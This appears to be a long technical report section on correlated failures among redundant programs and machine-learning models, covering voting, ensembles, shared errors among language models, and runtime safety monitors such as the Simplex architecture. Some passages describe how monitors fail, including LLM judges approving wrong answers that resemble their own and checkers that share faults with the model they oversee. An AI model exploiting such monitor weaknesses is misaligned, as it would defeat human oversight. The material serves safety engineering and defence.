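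If two programs independently fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, they should share Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T failures on average. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more than that, and on edge cases 72% did. The formula treats all tests as equally difficult, so part of the excess comes from hard tests that many programs fail, an effect Eckhardt and Lee had described in theory. Shared failures make a vote less reliable whether they occur because a test is hard or because the programs share a misconception.

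To measure what this costs, Nogueira and colleagues calculate the "redundancy effectiveness" of a group of three or five programs. A program or a vote scores 1 on a problem if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The effectiveness is

(score of the vote − average score of its members) / (score expected under independence − average score of its members)

The numerator is the gain from voting, and the denominator is the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently. The denominator is zero for some groups, so the study adds up the numerators and the denominators over all groups before dividing.

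Suppose three programs each fail one of 30 tests, so all three score 0. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two pass any given test is 1 − 3(1/30)² + 2(1/30)³, or about 0.9967. The probability that the vote passes all 30 tests is then 0.9967³⁰, or about 0.91. If the vote passed every test in only 39% of such groups, because two programs failed the same test in the other 61%, the effectiveness would be 0.39/0.91, or about 0.43.

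That is also the value the study found for groups of three:

| Group of programs | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Using different models helped most, different languages helped somewhat, and different prompts hardly helped. Two more versions added almost nothing. The average score rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five. If the programs had failed independently, it would have risen to about 0.95.

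Programs can also fail on different tests for the same reason. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most failed because they used the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. Comparing only the test results would have made these programs seem more diverse than they were.

The study did not include the largest models available. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, so 0.43 may not hold for newer ones. But contest problems are short and precisely specified, and real specifications leave more room for shared misunderstandings.

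### Better than an average version, or better than the best

All three studies reject independence, and in all three a vote beat the average single program. In the July study, however, no combination beat the best single program. The strongest pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97 together, while GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone. For one pair of weak models, voting among five versions made the results worse. In the repetition of the 1986 experiment, none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so any one of them would have done at least as well as any triple.

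But a developer has to choose a version before running the million tests. All 48 programs had passed their 200 acceptance tests, and a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 tests. Voting is useful when nobody can tell which version is good, provided that most of the versions do not share the same fault.

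## Do separately trained models make different mistakes?

The designer could train a second model from scratch instead of copying the vehicle's model. Programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same parts of a task, but nobody writes a trained model's rules by hand. Its errors depend partly on chance, such as the random starting values of its weights and the particular images the developers collected. A second training run changes some of these factors, so the second model should avoid some of the first one's errors. How many it avoids depends on what the two models still have in common.

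### What averaging can remove

An ensemble is a group of models that process the same input, and developers often combine the models by averaging their outputs. Suppose n models each estimate the distance to a person in the vehicle's path. If developers repeated the training many times, the estimates for this person would scatter around an average. The bias b is the difference between that average and the true distance, and the variance σ² measures the scatter. The expected squared error of one model is b² + σ².

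The variance of the sum of n estimates consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Here ρ is the correlation between two models' deviations from the average, which is not quite the same as the correlation between their failures. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging leaves the bias at b, because all the values are off by b in the same direction.

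Suppose the people who labelled the training images measured distances from a point 0.5 m behind the front bumper, so every model places people 0.5 m too far away. Suppose also that σ is 0.4 m and ρ is 0.5. One model then has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Averaging four models reduces it to 0.35, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.33. If the deviations were independent, averaging four models would reduce it to 0.29, of which 0.25 comes from the bias.

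The correlation ρ is positive when models share training images, since an unusual batch of images shifts all their predictions in the same direction. Averaging can also cancel biases, but only if they differ in direction. If one model places people 0.5 m too far away and another places them 0.3 m too near, their average is off by only 0.1 m.

Voting on yes-or-no outputs has a similar limit. For trained models, Eckhardt and Lee's "difficulty" of an input is the proportion of retrained models that would fail on it. If most retrained models would miss a particular person, a majority vote does not help.

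### Small image networks

In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues measured the effect of separate training to find out whether redundancy could reduce the testing that driverless cars need. They trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise either handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) or the subjects of tiny colour photographs (CIFAR10). The two networks in each pair had the same or separate training images, the same or different architectures (arrangements of layers), and the same or different methods of choosing the random starting weights. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

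| Training images | Letters: failure correlation | Letters: average accuracy | Photographs: failure correlation | Photographs: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73 to 0.74 | 72% |
| Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 90% | 0.65 to 0.66 | 66% |

Changing the architecture or the starting weights shifted the correlation by no more than 0.01. This was a weak test of architecture, since the second design had just one more layer than the first. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares models for tables, images and text. It reports that models with similar architectures tend to make similar errors, so larger differences in design may matter more. It also found that every correlation between the models' errors was positive.

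Separate images lowered the correlation, but the networks trained on them were also less accurate, even though Gottschalk and colleagues limited every network to half of the available images to keep the comparison fair. Applying the formula for joint failures to their figures, both networks fail on about 6.5% of letter images whether or not they shared training data, so the two effects roughly cancel out. For photographs, both fail on about 22% of images with shared training data and about 26% without. The pair with the lower correlation is therefore no safer, and may be worse.

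An earlier experiment with handwritten digits supports the same conclusion. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) split 60,000 training images into halves and trained one network on each. The two networks were right on 99.42% and 99.56% of test images. Adding up their output scores gave 99.57%, no better than the 99.58% reached by a single network trained on all 60,000 images. Neither experiment tested adding a second collection from a different source, which is more promising because two collections from the same source tend to lack the same situations.

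The two networks' errors overlapped most where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by how confident the networks were in their answers. For letters, the failure correlation in the least confident group was about 0.45 when the networks were trained on the same images and 0.27 when they were trained on separate ones. In the most confident group, it was 1.0 in both cases, so the two networks failed on the same images. Some of those images may have had wrong labels. But if the vehicle's models behaved like this, a rule that applied the brakes whenever they disagreed or were unsure would not catch their most confident mistakes.

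Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to fail on different images. Whenever one network chose a wrong answer, the second network received a penalty of −log(1 − q), where q was the probability the second network gave to that answer. With a moderate weight on this penalty, the correlation for letters fell to about 0.5 and the pair's accuracy rose by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. With a very large weight, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%.

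In a group of five networks, at least one was right on 96% of the letters without the penalty and on 97% with a suitable penalty. If the networks' mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been almost 100%. Even 96% is better than the 91% or 92% that each network achieved alone, and the difference matters for a machine that can act on a single warning.

A machine that can stop when its channels disagree can also benefit from two different networks. Doran and Reif compared a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, with a convolutional one, which looks for small patterns across the image. The fully connected network was wrong on about 1.6% of the digits and the convolutional one on 0.42%. They agreed on the same wrong digit in only 0.19% of cases, so comparing their answers more than halved the undetected errors of the better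 network, but it also meant stopping on another 1.6% of images. If the networks had failed independently, they would have agreed on a wrong digit in less than 0.01% of cases. The test had only 10,000 images, so 0.19% is just 19 images.

### Larger vision models

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from eight families such as Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo. Models in the same family share architecture, training data and training methods. On about 20,000 questions from a test called VQAv2, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. These values are close to those for the small networks, although models from different organisations, with billions of weights and far more training data, might be expected to differ more. The tasks are so different that the match may be partly a coincidence.

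The variance formula shows what such correlations do to an ensemble. If n models have a correlation of ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.53, 17 models are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise this above 1.9. Bugaud used another method, which takes the whole pattern of correlations into account, and arrived at 2.5 to 3.6 independent models, depending on the set of questions.

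A vote among 17 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, scored 86.70% on VQAv2, compared with 86.29% for the best single model. On GQA, which tests reasoning about the objects in a scene, the vote scored 64.02% and the best model 64.25%. Part of the problem was that five of the models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so an error they shared counted five times. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it.

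Giving each family one vote recovered about a quarter of those questions but lost slightly more elsewhere, because weak families gained influence. Bugaud got the largest improvement by training another model on questions with known answers to judge which candidate answer to trust. Its inputs included how many families supported each answer and how accurate the supporting models were. This raised the score on GQA to 66.47%, more than two points above the best single model. The models' different answers therefore contained useful information that a simple vote did not use.

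People and vision models share fewer errors. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of large vision models on images unlike those they were trained on, compares them with people by a measure called error consistency. If c_obs is the proportion of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the proportion expected if they failed independently, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

When the two being compared are equally accurate, κ equals their failure correlation ρ. κ ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), it ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 between repeated runs of one vision-language model. A person is too slow to operate the vehicle's brakes, but could check its recorded images for people the model missed.

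### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions show whether two models that both fail also choose the same wrong answer. If three models vote and each gives a different wrong answer, their disagreement is a warning, but if two give the same wrong answer, that answer wins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted such agreements in the published results of two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

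| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement by chance is less likely on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than would be expected by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

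Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature adds to the agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models from different companies, both of average accuracy, agreed on about 60% of their joint errors. If both were one standard deviation above average, the estimate rose to about 74%. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies therefore gets fewer errors, but the two models are especially likely to share the ones that remain.

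In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. They object that error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Their measure, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the probability that they would choose the same option if they were right independently of each other and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Like error consistency, CAPA divides the excess of observed over expected agreement by the largest excess possible.

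Suppose two models each put all their probability on one of four options, and each is right 70% of the time. Their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they agree on 76% of questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher CAPA, so their mistakes were more alike.

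It is less clear why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with the difficulty of the question. They therefore doubt that much of the trend arises because accurate models fail only on hard questions, where a tempting wrong option misleads all of them. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues also suspect that replacing the common transformer architecture with an alternative such as Mamba would not be enough to make models differ. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that different models represent information internally in similar ways.

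Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong and good models answer those questions correctly. The test then counts their correct answers as shared errors. These questions make up about 7% of the recorded errors for a model that scores 70%, but 20% for one that scores 90%. The apparent similarity would then rise with accuracy even if the models' real errors did not become more alike.

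Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another's work, because the checker approves wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves.

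Using different models can still help a lot when one favourable decision is enough. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. If all employers used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. With 20 employers each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Completely random rankings would have left out 0.3%, but that is not a realistic target because some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

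### Predicting which models will fail together

A designer who wants two dissimilar models could look for signs of difference before testing them on the actual task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find such signs in ordinary text. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models, collected 50 responses to each, and measured how well a compression program could shorten pairs of responses. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

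(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

Suppose two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they need 700 bytes when joined, the distance is 300/500 = 0.6. If they share more patterns and need only 500 bytes, it is 0.2. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement with the characters of each text shuffled, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled texts accounted for. The remaining distance reflects how the models arrange their text, not just which characters they use.

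They compared this distance with the models' wrong answers on ten sets of exam-style questions, from school mathematics to expert-level science. On all ten, models that were further apart shared fewer errors. The average excess of identical wrong answers over chance, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.167 for the closest fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the most distant fifth. Similarity in the meaning of the responses did not predict shared errors, as the excess was about 0.14 for pairs with similar and dissimilar meanings alike.

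The link is too weak to rely on for any single pair. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, so the distance accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a group of models chosen this way votes better. The measure could help narrow a list of candidates because it requires no questions with known answers, but a designer would still have to test the chosen pair on the real task.

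### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from twelve developers. The test included 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without internet access and with randomness set as low as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an accuracy of 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models guessing among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

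The 15 models tested by Manrique and colleagues had an average accuracy of 0.746, and a majority vote of the models beat 11 of them. The paper concludes that voting "does not help", which is true in comparison with the best model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on at least 98% of the questions. The vote therefore achieved about two fifths of the possible gain over the average, close to the share that Nogueira and colleagues measured for groups of generated programs.

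As with the generated programs, the vote is useful mainly when you cannot tell which model is good. Here a few hundred checked questions would have been enough to identify Gemini 3.1 Pro as the best model, because its lead over every other model was statistically significant. Manrique and colleagues did not weight the votes by accuracy, so models with accuracies below 0.6 counted as much as the most accurate ones.

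They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Their finding that models cluster by ability and not by developer needs similar caution. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, resembled Gemini 3.1 Pro more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the comparison counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so accurate models would have clustered together even if their errors had been unrelated.

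Some of the shared failures came from missing information. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution whose text the models had not received, and another depended on a court ruling that Manrique and colleagues consider too recent for the models' training data. Adding more models of the same kind would not help with such questions, but giving a model the missing document might.

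### Giving the models different inputs

Different inputs also produced the lowest failure correlation in the image experiments, at least among networks not trained specifically to fail differently. Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional handwritten digit, each from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25. Training networks on separate images had lowered the correlation for letters by only about 0.13, to 0.58. Among Bugaud's models, the correlation was only 0.14 lower between different families than within the same family.

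The networks that saw different views were right only 70% to 82% of the time, so the low correlation may be partly due to some views being unclear. Combining the networks still helped considerably. A single network failed on about 25% of the digits, but all five failed together on only 3%, compared with 0.1% if their failures had been independent. At least three of the five were right on 82% of the digits. Training the networks to fail differently did not improve on this.

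A correlation of 0.25 between the warehouse vehicle's two channels would mean about 0.028 serious injuries a year. That is well below the 0.10 with an identical copy but still above the owner's limit of 0.02. This is only an illustration, because a correlation measured on digits that networks often misread may not hold for a vehicle that misses a person once in 1,000 demands.

Changing the input can even help a single network. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that their network had misclassified and rotated each one in steps. The network recognised every image at some angle, and ten of them at about 340°. Another view can therefore contain the missing information, but someone who doesn't already know that the digit is an 8 cannot tell which angle gives the right answer.

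*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that approve an action by a two-out-of-three vote. In its simulation, a fault in the evidence that all three reviewers shared led to an unsafe approval in 97.3% of cases. Using different models for the reviewers reduced this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate sources of evidence reduced it to 6.7%. Separate sources also raised the rate of disagreement from 26% to 91%, which would alert an operator that something was wrong. The reviewers' responses to faulty evidence were programmed into the simulation, so these figures illustrate how the fault spreads but do not measure how real models behave.

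Physically different sensors provide more diversity than different views from the same kind of camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in outward-looking sensors, gives the example of a radar that still measures distances when sunlight blinds the camera. But it argues, from the types of fault rather than measured correlations, that such sensors can also fail together. If their calibration is wrong, the computer places objects in the wrong position even though each sensor appears to be working. On the warehouse vehicle, if the camera and laser scanner shared a bracket, a knock from a passing forklift could turn both away from the vehicle's path, and neither would detect the person standing in it.

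## Which measures do reduce the risk of a learned error?

The warehouse vehicle causes 0.11 serious injuries a year. The learned error accounts for 0.10 of these, and adding a second copy of the model doesn't change that. The owner tolerates 0.02 a year. The designer can make a miss less probable by changing the model, the situations it is used in, or what else can apply the brakes, and can also make a miss less severe.

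### Correcting the model

The most direct measure is to find out why the model misses people and train it again. The right correction depends on the source of the error. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, SNCF and other companies, distinguishes three sources. The chosen type of model may be unable to express the right rule, whatever its weights. The training data are only a sample of what the model will meet. And the training procedure may settle on weights that are not the best ones for those data. More images of crouching people improve the sample, but they don't help if the network is too small to tell a crouching person from a sack. If the objective or the labels are wrong, developers have to correct those first.

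Engineers also have to find the cause of an error. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) warns that they cannot guess every potential cause of failure and that new causes can appear when settings change. It favours methods that group failures automatically, which would put cases of missed crouching people together, for example. But these methods need recorded failures, and a test without crouching people cannot show that the system misses them.

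Retraining can shift all of a model's weights, so it may also create new errors. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) conclude in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, because they cannot trace the effects of retraining in detail. For the vehicle, revalidation means another 15,000 test demands without a miss.

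Suppose retraining removes nine tenths of the learned misses, but on 0.0001 of demands the new model misses people whom the old one recognised. Including hardware faults, the vehicle then misses people on 0.0003 of demands and causes 0.03 injuries a year. This rate is much lower than before but still above the limit.

### Restricting the conditions of use

A learned error does harm only when something triggers it. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues discuss aircraft that find the runway by camera. They want developers to specify the conditions in which such a system may operate, such as weather, geography and time of day.

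Suppose nine in ten encounters with crouching people in the warehouse happen in the aisles where staff pick goods from the bottom shelves. If the vehicle stays out of those aisles and nothing else changes, including the model, injuries from the learned error fall from 0.10 to 0.01 a year. Hardware faults add another 0.01, so the total of 0.02 just meets the owner's limit.

The drawback is that someone else has to move the pallets in those aisles. The restriction also works only for triggers that the designer knows about and can exclude. A map in the vehicle's computer can keep it out of an aisle, but it cannot prevent a worker from crouching in the main corridor to tie a shoelace.

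### Stopping when an input is unfamiliar

No designer can list every trigger. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of a 512 by 512 pixel image in which each pixel can have 2²⁴ colours. The number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. Some designs therefore try to detect, during operation, when an image is unlike the training data, and then stop or slow the machine.

One method is to compare the outputs of several networks and look for disagreement. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes giving each network a different activation function in one layer, and choosing a different layer for each network. An activation function is the formula by which a unit turns its inputs into an output. Training pulls the networks towards the same answers on familiar images but not on unfamiliar ones, where their outputs may diverge.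 They may also agree on a wrong answer, as the small image networks did where they were most confident.

Another method is to train a separate model to predict when the first is wrong. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues built a chain of three models to read German road signs and tested it on 12,630 images. A meta-classifier estimates how likely the first model is to be right about an image. If the estimate is high enough, the chain uses the first model's answer. Otherwise the image goes to a second model, trained on the images that the first stage rejected, and then to a third. The last stage can also give no answer.

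| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | none |
| Chain that must answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | none |
| Chain that may refuse | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

Most of the gain came from refusing to answer. According to the published counts, the first model alone made 4,738 errors. The chain answered 1,188 of those images correctly and refused another 2,596. It also refused 937 images that the first model had answered correctly. The networks were small, and Aldomà and colleagues note that more accurate ones could replace them, so the trade-off between fewer errors and more refusals matters more than the exact percentages.

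The meta-classifiers were trained on the same images as the models they check, so errors in both can have a common cause. If those images show no crouching people, the meta-classifier has no example of a model missing one either.

False stops can also make such a detector impractical. In a comparison that Forsberg and colleagues cite, the more cautious methods rejected more wrong outputs but also marked correct ones as doubtful. Suppose the vehicle judges one scene a second around the clock, or 31.5 million a year. A detector that wrongly flags one scene in 10,000 would stop it about nine times a day. If the detector also caught 80% of the learned misses, injuries would fall to 0.03 a year. A supervisor who grew tired of the stops might make the detector less sensitive, so that it caught fewer crouching people.

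### Adding a sensor that works on another principle

A laser scanner measures how far away things are, so it doesn't matter to the scanner whether a person looks like the people in the training images. Suppose that either channel can apply the brakes, and that the scanner misses 5% of the people whom the camera channel misses. Injuries then fall to

0.11 × 0.05 = 0.0055 a year,

or one in about 180 years. The earlier figure of 0.00012 assumed that the scanner missed people independently of the camera. At 5%, the scanner fails about 45 times as often on the camera's misses as independence would imply, but the vehicle is still well within the limit. The scanner could miss up to 18% of these people before injuries exceeded 0.02 a year.

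The scanner's average performance matters much less than its performance on the people the camera misses. A scanner that missed one person in 50 would lead to two injuries a year if used alone, but it would be good enough as a second channel if it detected at least 82% of the people the camera missed. A useful test therefore concentrates on the people and situations for which the camera fails.

Other industries rely on the same measure. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, reports that the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is software faults shared by all identical copies, and that design diversity is the established defence. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed the same way as the primary ones.

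Running different models on one camera is a poor substitute. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), researchers tested several object detectors on images with simulated camera faults. Some faults did little harm. Banding, for example, lowered one detector's score from 88% to 84% at worst. With another fault, one detector still scored about 89% at finding objects, while the rest scored zero or could not run. Overall, no detector was significantly more robust than the others.

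Different sensors also have to stay separate up to the decision. Kirchner et al. (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose a neural network with a separate input branch for each sensor and a shared stage that merges the branches. They compare the branches to redundant subsystems without common causes of failure, and the merging stage to a hardware voter. The second comparison is doubtful, because a voter follows a fixed rule while the merging stage learns its rule from data. If nobody in the data crouched, the merging stage might learn to treat scanner readings near the floor as clutter. The vehicle would then still have only one channel, even with both sensors working.

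### Letting a simple function overrule the model

The second channel does not have to do the whole job. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller runs the machine for as long as a much simpler one could still rescue it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that comes with no guarantees, a high-assurance controller that engineers have designed to keep the machine safe, and a decision module that switches between them. On a vehicle, they repeat the following steps many times a second:

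1. The sensors measure the vehicle's state, including its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. The complex controller, which may be a trained model, proposes an action, such as driving on at 4 m/s.
3. The decision module calculates whether the simple controller could still bring the vehicle to safety after that action.
4. If it could, the vehicle carries out the proposal.
5. If it could not, the simple controller takes over and, in this case, brakes.

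In the third step, the module only checks whether a way out remains, not whether the proposal is good. Engineers can therefore leave the model unverified. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the arrangement limits the learned controller's authority instead of proving the controller correct.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, apply the idea to driverless cars that overlook obstacles. They examined four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the vehicle did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so ignored the person. To avoid a collision, a vehicle only has to know which space is occupied, not what occupies it. Their checker therefore leaves out classification, the hard part, and uses a geometric method that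 groups the points measured by a laser scanner.

Because the method is simple, they could work out its limits. It always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the scanner. Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 5 cm. The checker then detects anything at least 10 cm high from 5 m away. Suppose also that the vehicle takes 0.25 seconds to react and then loses 2 m/s of speed every second. From a speed of v it needs 0.25v + v²/4 metres to stop, which at 4 m/s is 1 + 4 = 5 m. Up to that speed, the vehicle always stops in time for such an obstacle, whatever the model outputs. Training data do not enter into the calculation.

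*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions of the guarantee for a later version. The sensors and brakes must work, and obstacles must stand still or move away. The guarantee does not cover a person who steps out from behind a rack 2 m ahead, which is an important case in a warehouse. To cover it, the designer would have to set a lower speed limit that allows for people's walking speed and for what the racks hide.

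The checker must also not depend on the model it checks. Suppose one learned step prepares the sensor data for both the obstacle detector and the checker, and a fault in that step has already made the detector fail. If the fault spreads to the checker with a probability of 0.5 and then leads to a wrong action with a probability of 0.8, the vehicle acts wrongly in 40% of such cases. Under the paper's assumptions, a separate checker would prevent all of these wrong actions. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit this dependence.

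The checker does use the model's lane detection, because the obstacle detector does not depend on it. The checker can then ignore obstacles well outside the car's lane. But both outputs come from the same trained model and sensors, so one cause, such as a dirty lens, might spoil both. If the model missed a person and also placed the lane wrongly, the checker might not brake. The paper's guarantee does not cover such double faults.

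The model and the checker may also share a computer. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) separates them with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts. A crash in the model's part does not necessarily stop the checker, although both still use the same hardware.

### What overruling costs, and where it does not work

A cautious checker stops the machine when nothing is wrong. The 2022 design can only order a full stop and treats everything in view as equally critical. The 2026 version first sends the model the limits its proposal violated and requests a new proposal. It overrules the model only if the new proposal also fails.

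*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a related drawback for mobile robots. The complex controller may act freely only in states from which engineers have proved that the simple one can recover. If the proof is too cautious, the robot spends much of its time under the simple controller. The paper proposes using several simple controllers and a safe region that the robot recalculates to suit its situation. Continuously correcting the model's commands instead can cause "chattering", a rapid switching back and forth.

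For some tasks no simple check exists. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), a NASA talk, lists defining what the monitor should check among the challenges. Obstacles are an easier case, because the monitor only needs a distance. Forsberg and colleagues mention a landing aircraft that must not mistake a motorway for a runway. Both are long, flat and possibly empty, so a check for obstacles would accept either. Forsberg and colleagues expect that designing the monitors for a real safety-critical system would be extremely difficult, and they consider only the most valuable uses of neural networks worth the effort.

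A more capable checker, such as one that could recognise a runway, would probably need training itself and could then have learned errors of its own. It would probably also be less simple, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, treats simplicity as a key characteristic of monitors because it makes them reliable.

### Altering the input to a copy

Where no simple check exists, designers may still want to use several learned channels. Brando, Serra and colleagues argue in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) that redundancy and diversity can help reconcile neural networks with safety standards. BSC researchers have since proposed a way to get some diversity with few extra resources.

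Conventional redundant computers process the same input and must produce results that match bit for bit. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* compares the meaning of the results instead, for example whether both runs report a person with enough confidence. The input can then differ between the runs. The software might add a little random noise to one image, which changes the calculations but not what the image shows. BSC's *Safexplain DIVRED* is a freely licensed tool for making such changes to images and video.

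BSC claims that the method tolerates both model inaccuracies and random hardware faults. The claim about hardware is plausible, since a fault is less likely to distort two different calculations in the same way. Whether the method tolerates learned errors depends on how often the added noise corrects a wrong output. If either run can stop the warehouse vehicle, the noise would have to correct at least 80% of the learned misses to meet the owner's limit. The noise might help when the model only narrowly fails to detect a person. For a crouching person, it is even less likely to help than a second camera position.

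### Voting among models that may be faulty or hostile

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a vote among different models. Byzantine fault tolerance is a method by which networked computers reach agreement even if some of them break down or deliberately send false messages. To tolerate f faulty modules, a system needs 3f + 1 modules, and 2f + 1 of them must agree before it acts. Tolerating one fault therefore takes four modules, three of which must agree. Any two groups of three among the four have at least two members in common, and at least one of those is sound. A sound module never supports two conflicting decisions, so the system cannot adopt both.

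The authors acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if one cause affects more than f modules, and that modules with a shared bias can agree on a bad decision. They recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers. They cite *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay, 2024) for the claim that such ensembles combine models with independent errors. Other researchers have measured correlations of 0.5 and more between separately trained models, which does not support that claim.

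Suppose each of four modules misses one person in 1,000. In the last column of the table, 1% of demands are hard and each module misses a tenth of the hard ones, as in the earlier example of separately written programs.

| Event | Per million demands, if independent | Per million demands, with hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At least two modules miss, so the guarantee lapses | 6 | 523 |
| At least three miss, so a quorum drives on | 0.004 | 37 |
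| All four miss | 0.000001 | 1 |

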